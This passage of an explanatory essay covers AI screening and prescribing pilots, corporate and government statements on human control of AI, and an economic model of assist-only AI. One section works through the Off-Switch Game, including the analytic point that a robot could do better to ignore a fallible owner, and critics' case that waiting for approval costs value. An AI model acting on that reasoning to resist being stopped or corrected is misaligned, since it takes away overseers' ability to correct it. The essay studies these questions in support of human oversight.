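Later evidence suggests that the system's main benefit is getting more people tested. Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to either an AI eye examination during an ordinary appointment or the usual referral. Everyone in the AI group completed an examination within six months, compared with 22% of the others. Yet use spread slowly, and Wu and colleagues (2023) found only about 15,000 claims for this kind of screening in a large US insurance database that ran to mid-2023. The screening had been legally permitted for five years by then, so other obstacles,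 such as payment and equipment, must have mattered too.

Prescribing goes a step further because the machine chooses a treatment. In a Utah pilot that began on 5 October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, according to "Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions" (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for patients up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample. Utah had already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications.

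These numbers are reasonable for acne cream. If the first 100 prescriptions contained no serious mistakes, one could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 3%. After 500 with no serious mistakes, the limit would fall to 0.6%, which would still be unacceptable for a drug that could kill. The weekly sample protects less well against rare errors. If one prescription in 1,000 were dangerous and the physician checked 20 a week, finding one would take nearly a year on average. Patients may complain sooner, which is another reason to give them an easy way to reach a person.

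### Keeping the power to stop capable AI

Screening and prescribing systems can do only a few things, and a regulator can withdraw them. Some companies and governments now worry about AI so capable that people could no longer correct it. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. "Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control" (THE Journal, September 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept being shut down and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so it shows only how the company wants its models to behave.

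The UK Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, made a similar case to other governments on 30 November. In "We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI", from the Prime Minister's Office (November 2026), Burnham warned that AI may soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks.

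The reasoning behind both statements is that people will sometimes give an AI the wrong goal and can correct the mistake only if the AI lets them. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) formalised part of this reasoning in *The Off-Switch Game*. Suppose a robot is considering an action that has an 80% chance of gaining its owner 10 points and a 20% chance of losing her 20. If the robot acts without letting her stop it, she gains 4 points on average. If it lets her stop it, and she always knows whether the action would help or harm her, she gains 8 on average. A robot that is unsure what its owner wants therefore has a reason to let her switch it off.

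If the owner misjudges one case in five, whether the action is good or bad, her average gain falls to 5.6, which is still better than the 4 she gets when the robot ignores her. If she is wrong more than a third of the time, the robot would do better to ignore her. The argument for human control is therefore weaker when people are poor judges of the robot's action.

Critics also object that waiting can cause harm. If consulting the owner delays the action and reduces her payoff by 2, she is left with 3.6, which is less than she would have had without the consultation. Security software that needs approval before blocking an attack may get it too late to prevent a theft. A hospital that holds back a good diagnostic system may lose patients the system would have saved. Competition makes this worse, because a company or country that waits may fall behind one that does not. Burnham's proposal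 for an international agreement is partly a response to that problem, though countries would need some way to check that others were complying.

Higher stakes can justify more delay. If the bad outcome meant a loss of 30 instead of 20, acting alone would be worth 2, and consulting the same fallible owner would be worth 3.2 even after subtracting the loss from waiting. The objection applies much more to approving every action than to keeping the power to stop the system. A company can let an AI agent work at full speed and lose almost nothing by keeping a stop switch it seldom uses. But a switch helps little when the damage takes nine seconds, as it did at PocketOS, so people need to set limits on fast systems beforehand.

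### Who gains when AI may only assist

A strict requirement for human decisions would also change who earns what. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2025) modelled an economy in which people's knowledge ranges from 0 to 1. Each task brings a problem of random difficulty, and someone with knowledge of 0.5 can solve half of the problems. A worker who gets stuck can ask a more knowledgeable person, called a solver, but helping takes the solver's time.

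Suppose answering a request for help takes half as long as a task. A solver with knowledge of 0.9 can then support four workers with knowledge of 0.5, because each needs help with half their tasks. Together the five complete 3.6 tasks on average, compared with 2.9 if they worked alone.

Now add an AI with knowledge of 0.5 and plenty of computing power to run it. If the law lets it work autonomously, it can do tasks itself or help others. If the law restricts it to assisting, it can only help. With people's knowledge spread evenly between 0 and 1, the model's equations give these earnings:

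| | No AI | AI may only assist | AI may also work alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least knowledgeable person | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Most knowledgeable person | 1.58 | 1.52 | 2.00 |
| Average | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74 |

When the AI can work alone, the best solvers supervise AI workers instead of helping people. The least knowledgeable people then compete with the AI for work and get help from weaker solvers. When the AI may only assist, it does not compete with them, and its help is almost free because much of the computing power would otherwise be idle. The most knowledgeable people lose a little because some of their former workers now ask the AI for help.

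In this example, the restriction lowers people's average earnings by about 5% but leaves the poorest much better off. Total output falls by more than that, because it also loses what the idle AI would have produced for the owners of the computers. If the AI is capable enough, even the least knowledgeable people gain from letting it work alone, although they gain more if it may only assist.

Ide and Talamàs think this explains why studies of AI at work seem to disagree. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that an AI assistant helped less skilled customer-support staff most, while Berger and colleagues found fewer advertisements for junior office jobs after ChatGPT appeared. The assistant only gave advice, whereas firms may have seen ChatGPT as a substitute for junior staff. This is plausible, but the studies also differ in many other ways. Ide and Talamàs cited a third study, on materials scientists,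 in the February 2025 version of their paper. MIT disowned that study in May, and Ide and Talamàs's November slides do not include it.

The model applies only loosely to the laws in force. Article 22 restricts significant decisions about individuals, so it does not stop a firm from letting an AI write software or run a warehouse. The model also leaves out harmful mistakes, so it cannot show whether a restriction improves safety enough to justify the lost output. Nor does it consider taxation as another way to reduce inequality. A government could let AI work alone and tax the extra output to support the people who lose from it, provided that it could collect the tax and that later governments kept paying.
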